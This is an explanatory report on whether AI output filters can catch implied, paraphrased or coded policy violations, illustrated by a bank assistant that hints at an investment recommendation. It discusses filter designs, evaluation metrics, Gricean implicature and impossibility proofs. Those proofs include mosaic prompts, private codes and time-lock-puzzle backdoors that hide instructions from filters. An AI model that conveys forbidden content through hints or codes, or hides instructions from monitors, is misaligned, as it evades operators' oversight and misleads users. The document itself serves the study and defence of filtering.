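# Can output filters detect implied or paraphrased policy violations?

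## How output filters work, and what counts as implied or paraphrased

An output filter is a program that checks an AI system's text against a written policy and can stop it before a user reads it. Companies that run chatbots use output filters because training does not reliably keep a language model from writing what its operator forbids. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI risk, describes filtering as an extra layer of protection that works when a user asks a question, whereas most other safety methods act during training. The policy may cover weapons, self-harm or hate speech, but it may also cover ordinary business matters, such as a bank not wanting its assistant to give investment tips.

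A writer can put a forbidden message into many different wordings, and can often get it across without stating it. Take a policy that forbids personal investment recommendations, and a user who asks, "Should I put my savings in X?", where X is a company's share. The assistant, which speaks in the persona of a human adviser, might give any of these answers:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Buy X." |
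| Paraphrase | "X is where your savings should go." |
| Implicature | "I moved my mother's pension there last month." |
| Coded | A full-moon emoji and nothing else |

A paraphrase is a different wording with the same meaning. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer infers from the words and the context. Coded language is words or signs with a second meaning that only some readers know. For example, some amateur investors use the moon to mean a share price about to rise. A user who knows that convention would take all four answers as a yes. A filter may not, depending partly on how much of the conversation it receives.

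### Where the filter sits

A filter can take in the prompt, the answer, or both. Because a prompt filter runs before the model writes anything, it takes little compute but has no information about the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give cases where one is harmful and the other is not. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but it may get a safe reply, such as a refusal or an account of how fire investigators work. An innocent request can also draw a harmful reply. They therefore label each answer by its own content, regardless of how its prompt is labeled.

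In the investment example, all four answers follow the same question, so a prompt filter cannot distinguish them from a polite refusal. It can only block the question, which prevents hinted and coded answers but also leaves everyone who asks without an answer.

An answer filter has the opposite gap because it receives only the answer. Lenin and colleagues point out that the harm in "Sure, here is the recipe" depends entirely on what the user asked for. The pension answer is a clearer example. It works as a recommendation after "Should I put my savings in X?" but is small talk after "What did you get done last month?" when the topic is a bank branch or a new pension provider. The filter must classify the answer the same way both times, so it is wrong at least once, however good its grasp of language.

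An exchange classifier, a filter that reads the answer together with its prompt, removes that obstacle. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one built at Anthropic that first assesses the prompt, then keeps assessing the reply in light of the prompt as the model writes it. They switched to this design because some disguised answers look harmless when read without the question.

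A filter that sees the prompt may learn to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. It can score well this way because, in most training collections, harmful answers follow harmful prompts and are harmful from the first word. Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with matched pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Their filter handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly when trained on conventional data. To correct this, they trained it a second time on answers built to expose the shortcut.

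Many published filters do more than one job. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, lists three for the widely tested filter WildGuard: detecting malicious intent in prompts, detecting risk in answers, and recognising refusals. BeaverDam, another filter it lists, judges an answer together with its prompt. A score for WildGuard may therefore measure its work on prompts, which by itself is weak evidence of how well it would catch an implied violation in an answer.

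### Word lists, guard models and LLM judges

The simplest filter is a word list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a commercial filter that blocks prompts or answers containing an exact match for an item on the operator's list. The list can hold up to 10,000 items of at most three words each. An operator who lists "buy X" catches the plain answer but misses the paraphrase, which has only the share's name in common with it. Listing "X" would catch the paraphrase, but it would also block every neutral sentence about the company's history or its share price. The pension answer would still get through because it refers to the share as "there".

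A guard model is trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, usually with a score. Its developers collect thousands of examples, label each one according to the policy, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that this kind of classifier never receives the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If nearly all the examples labelled as recommendations contain a verb like "buy" or "invest", a rule about verbs fits the examples about as well as a rule about recommendations, so the model may learn the wrong rule.

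The categories are usually fixed as well. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the shift from early services such as Google's Perspective API, which were not designed for long conversations, to guard models based on language models. The newer models handle length and nuance better, but adding a category still requires new labels or new training.

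An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the policy and the text and returns a verdict, often after written reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model adapted for this job, applies an operator's policy to prompts, answers or whole chats, and the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one such judge, which labels stored conversations. The judge's instructions tell it to find the relevant criteria and boundary notes in a long written definition, test the conversation against each, compare the result with positive and negative examples, and revise the verdict if a note or example contradicts it. The judge then returns a short reason, separate yes-or-no labels for intent and content, and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

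In principle, this procedure suits the pension answer because a judge can write out the step from "she moved the pension there" to "so she thinks X is a good investment". Whether judges do this in practice has to be tested. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own products, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to identify content in sensitive domains such as biology and self-harm, and passes only that content to its reasoning model. This saves money, but a hint reaches the reasoning model, which is better at interpreting hints, only if the small classifiers flag it as relevant.

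Some systems also use an activation probe, a small classifier that takes in a model's internal state instead of its text. Cunningham and colleagues use one as a first screen that takes little compute.

### From a score to a decision

Guard models and probes usually produce a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Recall is the share of true violations that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never reduces either, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

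A further measure, AUROC, leaves the threshold out. It is the probability that the filter scores a random violation above a random permitted text:

AUROC = P(score of a violation > score of a permitted text),

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1.0 to perfect ranking. Researchers like it because it allows comparison between filters with different thresholds, but it can hide exactly the failures that matter for implied meaning.

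Suppose an operator tests a filter on 100 permitted answers and 10 that break the investment policy. Among the permitted answers, 90 score 0.10, nine score 0.50 and one scores 0.95. Three of the violations are plain and score 0.99, and the other seven are hints and score 0.40. The operator will accept a false-positive rate of 1%, so they set the threshold at 0.90. The filter then flags one permitted answer and three violations, so its recall is 30%.

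Pairing each of the 10 violations with each of the 100 permitted answers gives 1,000 pairs for measuring the filter's ranking. The three plain violations outscore all 100 permitted answers, which puts 300 pairs in the right order. Each of the seven hints outscores 90 permitted answers, which adds another 630. The AUROC is therefore 930/1,000, or 0.93. The filter misses seven of the ten violations, even though most readers would consider that AUROC good.

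The operator could lower the threshold to 0.30 and catch all ten, but the filter would then also flag ten of every hundred permitted answers. Because violations are rare in real traffic, these false alarms would far outnumber them. *Improving Labeling Consistency* gives a base rate of 0.88% for harassment in the production traffic it drew on. At that rate, 10,000 conversations contain 88 violations, and a false-positive rate of 10% produces about 991 false alarms. Operators therefore keep thresholds high, and texts that score just below the threshold go through.

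Measurements show the same pattern. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested WildGuard on prompts rather than answers, using harmful prompts that stated their aim more or less explicitly. On the indirect versions, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Filters that score an answer while the model is still writing it produce a score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so they need a more elaborate rule for when to stop the answer. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer as soon as one token scores at least 0.975, or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues wanted a rule that could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Rules that wait for a long run of high scores do well on benchmarks full of long answers, but they cannot stop one as short as "Buy X."

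### How a hearer works out what a speaker did not say

The standard account of unstated meaning comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* introduces it with an exchange in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." In Grice's terms, Barb said that she has to work and implicated that she is not going, which her sentence does not itself mean. If she did have to work but planned to go anyway, she would have misled Alan without lying.

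Grice explained such cases by a Cooperative Principle: contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Four maxims spell it out.

- Quality: say what you believe to be true and have grounds for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hearers assume that speakers broadly follow these rules. If a reply would break one when taken literally, they look for a further meaning that would not. In the pension case, the user asked about her own savings and the reply was about somebody else's pension, which seems irrelevant. She has no reason to think the assistant has stopped cooperating, so the reply must bear on her question somehow. It would if the assistant thought X was a sound place for money, since people are careful with a parent's pension. The assistant can expect her to reason this way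 and has done nothing to prevent it, so its reply implies that the answer is yes.

One of Grice's own examples has the same structure. As Bottyan recounts it, one speaker remarks that Smith does not seem to have a girlfriend these days, and another replies that Smith has been visiting New York a lot lately. The reply suggests that Smith may have a girlfriend there only if the listener assumes it is relevant to the first remark.

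The speaker can cancel an implied meaning because it rests on an assumption and not on the words. "I moved my mother's pension there last month, and I wish I hadn't" cancels the implied recommendation without contradiction, whereas "Buy X, but I am not telling you to buy X" contradicts itself. A change of context can also cancel an implicature, as the question about last month did. The speaker can also deny the meaning afterwards. The assistant could say that it was only talking about its mother, and an investigator who searches the transcript will find no sentence that contains a recommendation.

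Grice's theory has well-known problems, and two of them matter for filters. The first is what the encyclopedia calls overgeneration. The reasoning that yields the right implicature can usually yield wrong ones just as easily, and it looks convincing mainly because the reader already knows what the speaker meant. Suppose the assistant had answered, "X publishes its results in March." A reader could reason that this must be relevant, so it must mean yes, but could equally well conclude that it is advice to wait or that the assistant is avoiding the question. A filter that flagged every text from which someone could derive a recommendation would flag a lot of ordinary information.

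The other problem is that speakers do not always cooperate, though they can still imply things when they don't. A defendant who answers a question about a bank robbery with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" implies that he was elsewhere, whatever his aims and whether or not the prosecutor trusts him. This makes filtering simpler, because a filter can assess what a reasonable user would infer from the answer without determining what the language model intends, or whether it intends anything.

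### Rewording, inference and missing knowledge

Grice listed what a hearer relies on to work out what a speaker implies: the meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both speaker and hearer have access to all of these. The versions of the investment answer rely on different items in that list, so there is no single answer to whether filters can catch indirect violations.

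To catch a paraphrase, a filter has to recognise the same meaning in different words. "X is where your savings should go" openly recommends X, and anyone who knows English can see that. A filter that misses it is relying on specific wording.

To catch the pension answer, a filter has to infer the recommendation from the answer's wording, the question and common knowledge about pensions, because the wording alone does not state it. A filter can miss the recommendation because it did not receive the question, or because it received the question but did not draw the inference, and these two faults need different fixes.

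Interpreting the moon emoji requires knowledge from outside the post, which a filter may lack. Eric Goldman's blog post *A Single Emoji Could Constitute Securities Fraud* describes a shareholder lawsuit against the investor Ryan Cohen. Cohen bought a stake of about 9% in the failing retailer Bed Bath & Beyond, replied to a negative story about the company with a post that included a full-moon-face emoji, and later sold at a profit of $68 million. He argued that an emoji has no defined meaning and so cannot mislead anyone. In July 2023 a US federal court rejected that as a general rule, because context can settle the meaning of a symbol just as it settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. Investors in "meme stocks", shares that rise on internet enthusiasm, associate the moon with the phrase "to the moon", and the court found it plausible that they read the post as encouragement to buy or hold.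 As *Finfluencers and The Reasonable Retail Investor* (2024) notes, the ruling came on a motion to dismiss and found only that the claims were plausible. Goldman expected that the shareholders might need further evidence, perhaps from an expert on how that community talks.

Whether a case calls for inference or for knowledge the filter lacks depends on the filter. For a filter that receives only the answer, the pension remark is a case of missing knowledge, since the answer doesn't show what "there" refers to. If a judge was trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably included many uses of "to the moon". It may also infer that a lone emoji in reply to a yes-or-no question presumably means yes or no. But reasoning over the text won't reliably recover the meaning of a code that two people agreed on in private last week. If a coded term spreads, it can eventually become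 an ordinary synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this process for metaphors, which spread and finally become ordinary vocabulary, as "virus" did for computer programs.

A violation can also be both implied and paraphrased. Grice observed that most implicatures survive a change of wording, because they depend on what a speaker says rather than how she says it. "Mum's retirement money went into it in June" recommends X as much as the original did. Coded language usually doesn't survive rewording, because a synonym for the code word loses the second meaning. An experiment that paraphrases a hint tests whether a filter can handle both rewording and inference, so a miss does not show which ability failed.

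### What the rule forbids

Whether an implied meaning breaks a rule depends on the rule's wording. ESMA's *Communications not referring to one or several issuers* (2016), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, quotes EU law's definition of an investment recommendation aimed at the public, which covers information that suggests a strategy "explicitly or implicitly". Even a comment on a whole industry can qualify if the industry has so few companies that a reasonable investor could deduce which ones the writer favours.

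ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) gives more detailed cases of personal advice. The briefing is not binding, but it sets out what supervisors expect under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. A recommendation does not need words such as "buy", "sell" or "hold". Highlighting one product with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product" can be enough. Bare facts, such as a list of share prices or news about a company, normally are not. A firm that tells a client a product would suit her is still giving advice, even if it adds a disclaimer. Lenin and colleagues similarly label an answer unsafe if it opens with a refusal and then supplies the forbidden content. The pension answer would probably count as a suggestion under ESMA's test. To be advice, it must also either present X as suitable for this particular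 user or be based on her circumstances. Whether it does either is open to argument, though the question was about her own savings.

Commercial policies can define investment advice more broadly than ESMA does. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* shows operators how to define a forbidden topic in at most 200 characters, and its example definition of investment advice covers questions, guidance and recommendations about where to put money. One of its sample phrases is a question about whether stocks are a better investment than bonds. ESMA treats advice on that choice as generic and generally outside its definition. A topic rule like AWS's is easier for a filter to apply, because the filter only has to recognise the subject, not whether anyone made a recommendation, but it also blocks a good deal of harmless explanation.

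An operator could also forbid only direct instructions to buy, sell or hold. That policy permits the pension answer, so a filter that flags it has made a false positive, though the same flag would be correct under a policy written like the EU definition. A recall figure for implied violations therefore depends on which kind of policy the test set's labellers used.

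## Proofs about the limits of perfect filtering

Computer scientists have proved that, for some policies and some models, no filter can block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one. How far these proofs apply to a remark like "I moved my mother's pension there last month" depends on their assumptions about the model, the policy and the reader.

### Policies that an algorithm can decide

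A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the policy forbids it. A ban on the phrase "buy X" is decidable because a program can search the text from start to end for the phrase. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Running the program isn't enough to find out, because a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

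In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings, and call a model "full" if it could produce every finite string in response to some prompt. A filter is an algorithm that takes a prompt and an answer and returns "block" or "pass". It is exact if it makes no mistake on any answer the model can give. They prove that a full model has an exact filter if and only if the policy is decidable.

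If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the filter. For the converse, suppose that an exact filter exists and someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain string. The filter also needs a prompt, and it is only guaranteed to be correct if the model could give that string as an answer to that prompt. Since the model is full, at least one such prompt exists, and a search through all prompts and all the model's random choices, in a fixed order, will eventually find one. The filter is correct for that prompt and string, so the search and the filter together decide the policy. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have an exact filter.

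The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so guard models, LLM judges and exchange classifiers all face the same limit. Any filter for an undecidable policy must misjudge infinitely many strings, because if it misjudged only a finite number, its developers could add a list of corrections and make it exact. A filter that lets no violations through must therefore block infinitely many permitted answers, and one that blocks no permitted answers must let infinitely many violations through.

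Small changes to a policy can make it decidable or undecidable, as these examples from Amer and colleagues illustrate:

| What the policy forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a given number of steps | Yes |
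| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |

A filter that enforces its policy perfectly can also be of little use. A word list that blocks "buy X" is an exact filter for a policy that forbids the phrase "buy X", but it passes the paraphrase, the pension remark and the moon emoji. The bank wants to forbid recommendations, and the theorem doesn't apply to that policy until someone specifies which strings count as recommendations.

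### Answers of limited length

Deployed models stop at a maximum length, so they are not full and can give only finitely many answers. Any finite set of forbidden answers is decidable, because a program can store the whole set as a list. An exact filter therefore exists for every such model, even if only as an enormous lookup table. Amer and colleagues add that if the policy is undecidable without a length limit, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit.

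The obstacle is then the resources required rather than decidability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible answers of exactly ten tokens, far too many to store or label. A usable filter must therefore be a compact rule that classifies answers the same way as the table. The theorem leaves open whether such a rule exists for a given policy, and Amer and colleagues avoid claiming that it would require a lot of computation.

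They also point out that infinitely many mistakes may all fall on strings that the model almost never writes. Their example uses a finite collection of answers that covers, say, 99.9% of the model's output. A filter that passes the permitted answers in this collection and blocks everything else lets no violation through, and blocks a permitted answer less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, though there may be no general way to build it. The theorem therefore sets no minimum average error, and only measurement can establish how often a real filter is wrong.

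### Programs and private codes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem, from 1953, to filters. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

Suppose a program first runs an unrelated computation that may never finish, then does something that breaks the policy. The program breaks the policy only if the computation finishes. A filter that judged all such programs correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

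This matters for models that write software. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the difficulty is real. The theorem has little relevance to the pension remark, which has its effect when a person draws a conclusion from it, not when a machine runs it.

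Their other theorem concerns codes and applies even to answers of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in a reversible code when instructed to. They also require a filter to treat a coded text as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it and the plain version is forbidden.

Suppose the assistant writes, "X publishes its results in March." In some possible code, that sentence means "Buy X." If the filter cannot determine which codes the user knows, it cannot rule out that she will read the sentence as a recommendation. A code could likewise give any other harmless sentence a forbidden meaning. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a policy that accounts for all possible codes must permit everything or nothing.

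This conclusion depends on treating every conceivable code as possible. An operator could reasonably ignore a code that nobody is likely to have agreed on. A filter may also have evidence about the code if the user explained it earlier in the conversation. The authors accept that their theorem does not cover filters that combine information from prompts and answers. They also note that attackers usually don't know exactly which answers a filter permits, and that the models of 2023 made mistakes when following complicated instructions. Those mistakes are less of an obstacle to attackers now that models have improved.

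The theorem applies better to privately agreed codes than to the pension remark, because a filter can interpret the remark without knowing any code. The theorem is also compatible with the exact filters that Amer and colleagues find for answers of limited length. Their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues let whether a string is allowed depend on what its recipient can decode.

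### Violations spread over several answers

A user can also collect a forbidden message in parts. In separate conversations, she might ask which industries tend to do well when interest rates fall, which companies lead one of those industries, and what share of their savings cautious people keep in the stock market. Each answer can be ordinary information, but together they may come close to a personal investment recommendation. A filter that checks one answer at a time could judge each one correctly and still fail to stop the message.

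Glukhov and colleagues call requests of this kind "mosaic prompts". They argue that even a filter that allows only two answers can in principle be bypassed, because a long enough series of those answers can encode any text. Checking the prompts as well doesn't prevent this, since they can be as harmless as the answers.

The user of this method must know what to ask for and how the parts fit together. If the parts are single letters, the user must already know the whole text and so learns nothing. The risk is greater when the parts are hard to produce and easy to join. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want operators to treat filtering as a security problem and to add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. An operator could instead allow only combinations of prompts and answers approved in advance, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

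### Filters with less computing power than the model

Operators generally want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) proves, as its main theorem, that for some models no such prompt filter can detect certain harmful prompts, provided that a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle is secure.

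A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) gives the two essential properties: the sender can make the puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long sequence of steps, even for someone with many processors working in parallel. Ball and colleagues use the original design by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner from 1996. The sender picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a starting number r. The solution is

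s = r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver has to square r, take the remainder, square the result, and so on t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help much. The sender has a shortcut: anyone who knows p and q can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For a toy example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and so needs only 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t can be enormous, but the sender's calculation stays short.

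To use the puzzle against a filter, Ball and colleagues start with any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, such as a language model that makes a random choice at each token. They replace these random choices with a string that contains a puzzle and an instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The string looks random, so the finished prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. They then alter a model so that it recovers the string, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without time for the squarings cannot detect the instruction. The altered model nearly always behaves exactly like the original on ordinary prompts, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the difference.

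If a filter cannot distinguish disguised prompts from innocent ones, it must flag both at almost the same rate. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate on the innocent prompts would catch only about 1% of the disguised ones, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. WildGuard's AUROC of 0.96 on Karne's indirect prompts is much higher, which suggests that ordinary indirect wording gives much less protection from detection than encryption does.

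The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that any deployed model is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum smart contract. This is a good reason to distrust guarantees about a model that nobody has inspected, but it doesn't tell us how often a filter on an ordinary chatbot will fail.

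They also consider a filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them, which might destroy a hidden instruction. They prove that this fails too if the instruction is hidden with a watermarking method (a way of invisibly marking a model's text) that survives the filter's edits. The proof therefore applies to a filter that paraphrases prompts only if some watermark survives paraphrasing.

### The theorem about outputs

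Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that seems stronger at first. For every model whose answers vary enough, they construct an altered model and a measure of harm by which the altered model's answers are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from the original model's, even if the filter also reads the prompt and has more computing power than the model.

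However, Ball and colleagues' proof depends mostly on its measure of harm, which they build alongside the altered model. The measure extracts a hidden puzzle from the answer, solves it and assigns harm according to the message inside. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure while running. Ball and colleagues think of it as the outside world revealing the consequences of an answer. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to construct if harm is easy to recognise.

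The paper's example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A reviewer could well miss this implied violation. But the theorem is about hidden puzzles, and nobody has shown that spotting the subtle recommendation is as hard as solving one.

Unlike a puzzle, the pension remark works as a recommendation only if the user understands it within seconds, using knowledge that most adults share. A message that needs a long computation would be useless to her. If a filter can make the same inference with a reasonable amount of computation, the theorem is no reason to expect it to fail.

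A code with a secret key is different, because the key lets the intended reader decode the message quickly while everyone else sees ordinary text. Ball and colleagues based part of their construction on a 2024 method by Zamir that uses such a key to hide messages in a model's output. Understanding language better would not help a filter that lacks the key. Ball and colleagues also prove a matching theorem for prompts: if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model.

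### Whether the cryptographic assumption still holds

*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) traces the security of the 1996 design to the beliefs that nobody can factor n efficiently and that nobody can greatly speed up the repeated squaring. A filter that could factor n could use the sender's shortcut. AI systems produced several results in 2026 that bear on factoring, but none of the published ones breaks the puzzle.

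In October, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proved a new upper bound on the time needed to factor numbers without random choices, using the method that had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. The bound grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number's length, but the proof doesn't establish a polynomial running time, which is the usual standard for "efficient" here. The methods that code-breakers use in practice were already subexponential. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported progress against an older size of RSA key, which is also a product of two primes. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure, and the maker of a puzzle can choose a larger n.

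On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's guidance that the problem lies in a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography, and notes that the guidance still accepts RSA as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes more cautious advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that RSA is also affected. Until the details are public, outsiders cannot be sure that the puzzle is safe.

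*Beyond Identity Creation* (November 2026), which covers a related use of the squaring, still lists as an assumption that no faster method exists. The proofs that support this assumption cover only generic algorithms, which do not exploit the particular form of the numbers.

If someone broke the puzzle, the proofs of the main prompt theorem and the output theorem would no longer work as written. Newer puzzles are based on lattice problems, which may resist even quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof extends to them. The theorem about a shared secret key would still hold, since it assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An operator would gain little from the break, because invalidating a proof that filtering is hard does not produce a working filter.

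### Hints, readers and tolerated error

The theorem of Amer and colleagues defines a policy as a fixed set of strings, which fits implied recommendations poorly because they depend on what a reader infers. The pension remark is either in the set or not, but whether it recommends X depends on the question before it. The filter in the theorem may use the prompt, but the policy cannot vary with it. If the policy were instead a set of question-and-answer pairs, the same reasoning would apply if the model could give any answer to any question, though Amer and colleagues do not state that version of the theorem.

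Amer and colleagues do consider readers in a separate result, about a policy that forbids any message leading its recipient to a harmful action. They show that this policy is undecidable if the recipient can carry out every possible program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no investor can do. They say that this "is not a theorem about persuasion". If a bank defined a recommendation as whatever a trained reviewer would call one after five minutes' thought, none of these proofs would show that its policy is undecidable. The bank would still have to predict the reviewer's verdict, and reviewers might disagree.

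Exact control is easier when the violation is an action. If the bank's assistant can place orders, a program can check each order before it goes through and stop every purchase of X. Amer and colleagues prove that such control is exact for any fixed set of harmful actions, as long as the program can observe and stop each one. Controlling actions doesn't help with hints, because delivering the text is already the violation.

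They advise operators to write policies that state a tolerable error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, and say who reviews the mistakes. Such a policy would replace the promise that a system will never output something defined by its meaning or effect. They don't present this advice as a consequence of the theorem, and it makes sense even for a model with limited answers, where an exact filter exists but nobody can build it. The bank might accept a filter that misses 5% of recommendations in a random sample of conversations and 30% when paid testers try to obtain one, provided it blocks no more than 1% of permitted answers.

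The bank needs a separate figure for the testers because a low average error does not limit the damage a determined user can do. Amer and colleagues express this as a minimum expected loss per use, which is the chance that the user is an adversary, times the chance that the adversary succeeds, times the loss from each success. If one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the bank €10,000, the expected loss is at least €5 per use, however rarely the filter fails with everyone else.

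## Tests of whether language models understand implied meaning

These proofs do not show how often a real filter misses a hint. That depends first on whether the filter's language model can understand the hint. Researchers test this ability by giving a model a short scene or dialogue and asking what a speaker meant. Most of the dialogues are between people, and the model has no policy to apply, so the tests measure general comprehension rather than the filtering of prompts or outputs.

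### Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested language models on 600 exchanges in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. Their opening example is the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply "I wore gloves". They completed each exchange once with "which means yes" and once with "which means no", and marked a model correct if it gave the right version the higher probability. OpenAI did not release these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to answer yes or no. Guessing would score 50%. Human annotators averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

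Models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61% when they had no examples to follow. Models with further training on varied instructions scored higher, with ChatGPT at 72% and GPT-4 at 82%. GPT-4 reached the human average when prompted to reason step by step. An exchange classifier has much the same task when it reads "Should I put my savings in X?" followed by the pension remark.

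Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, prompted an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with worked examples of Grice's reasoning that spell out the steps from the literal reply to the implied answer. On the same 600 exchanges, accuracy was 63% with no examples, 71% with ordinary examples and 87% with worked examples. Only the prompt changed, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed.

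Some of these differences come from the test method. Using different wording and scoring, Ruis and colleagues measured 71% for the same model without examples, eight points more than Kim and colleagues did. The worked examples also include an instruction to assume that the reply answers the question. This assumption is true of every exchange in the test but not of every answer a filter checks.

### Choosing a reading and explaining it

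*Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 200 dialogues from a Chinese sitcom, each about seven turns long. For one line in each dialogue, the model had to choose between the implied meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong inferences. GPT-4 scored 94%, about the same as the 93% that ten native speakers averaged on a sample of 32 questions. The open model CausalLM scored 78.5%, and the other six models scored between 24% and 57%.

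The researchers then asked five of the models to explain the implied meaning in their own words, and had people rate how reasonable the explanations were. GPT-4 averaged 4.24. CausalLM averaged 2.33, no better than Chinese-Alpaca-2, which had chosen the right reading 41.5% of the time. CausalLM could therefore often recognize the correct interpretation but seldom write a good one itself.

*Is the Pope Catholic?* (2024), a later paper that reuses Kim's title, found a similar gap. On average, models were better at recognising what a speaker intends than at replying in a way that takes account of it. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) judged 22 models on written explanations of what speakers intended. Even models trained only to predict text showed some understanding, and results improved with model size, data and further training.

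A filter only has to return a verdict, so a poor explanation may not matter. But a multiple-choice question includes the correct interpretation among its options, and a filter gets that help only to the extent that its policy describes what to look for. A rule against investment recommendations at least suggests that the pension remark might be one, whereas a general rule against "harmful financial content" leaves more for the model to work out.

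### Scores in 2026

The newest results come from Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, published in November. They tested eight models on 943 questions in English and 943 in Chinese. Some questions are about short scenes that researchers wrote for the test, others are about dialogues from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or its Chinese counterpart, and 718 are about yes-or-no exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used. In the English results below, "flouted maxims" refers to cases where a speaker breaks one of Grice's rules to imply something.

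| | Indirect requests, written | Irony, written | Flouted maxims, written | Yes-or-no exchanges | Irony, sitcom | Flouted maxims, sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 98% | 86% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 80% | 85% | 66% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95% | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% | 47% |
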